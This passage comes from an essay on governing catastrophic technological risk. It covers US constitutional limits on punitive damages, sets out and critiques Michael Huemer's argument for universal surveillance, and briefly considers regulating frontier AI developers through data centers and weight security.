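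American constitutional law is also a serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. If the patients in the drug trial won $5 million, courts would almost certainly strike down an extra $10 billion in punitive damages for the danger to everyone else. Congress could instead charge developers for near misses, with the money payable to the public, though a developer might challenge a very large charge as an excessive fine.

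### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

Insurance and damages both require a company that someone can identify and bill. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, worries about a future in which almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. He presents this as an important argument against liberty and finds it hard to answer.

He starts by estimating that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, which most people would dismiss, would therefore mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

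Huemer then argues that technology lets people achieve larger effects at lower cost, and that nearly every tool that can do great good can also do great harm. Someone might use a home genetic engineering device to make an adorable kitten, or to make a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply, and at least one of the world's eight billion people will want to do so.

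Huemer considers three responses. A government could control the most dangerous technologies, but it might not recognise all of them in time. People could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. According to Huemer, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile defence system, the United States would build more missiles. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, so that others can step in when someone tries to destroy the world. Huemer does not welcome this, and he asks his readers for a better idea.

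Controlling dangerous technology is more workable for frontier AI than Huemer's general argument suggests, at least for now. Training the most capable models requires large data centers, which a government can find without reading anyone's messages. That may change as training becomes cheaper, and published weights can already spread beyond anyone's control. A libertarian who fears the surveillance Huemer describes therefore has a reason to accept narrow rules for a few developers today, such as a duty to keep dangerous weights secure.

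One of Huemer's readers suggested making manufacturers heavily liable for misuse of their products, so that they would check their customers carefully. This resembles Weil's approach, but it would not deter a manufacturer that could never pay for the damage. Another reader replied that the state has been the best technology in history for helping a small group ruin whole peoples, so a more powerful state is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed about the danger, but answered that recognizing it does not show how to stop a murderous individual.

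Huemer's answer is fair, but the danger from the state still has to be weighed against the benefits of monitoring. Suppose that constant surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 0.5 percent but create a 3 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship. On those figures, the surveillance would be worth having only if the dictatorship were less than half as bad as extinction, even before counting the loss of privacy. Huemer says that the monitoring must cover government officials above all, but he doesn't explain who would have the power to stop them.
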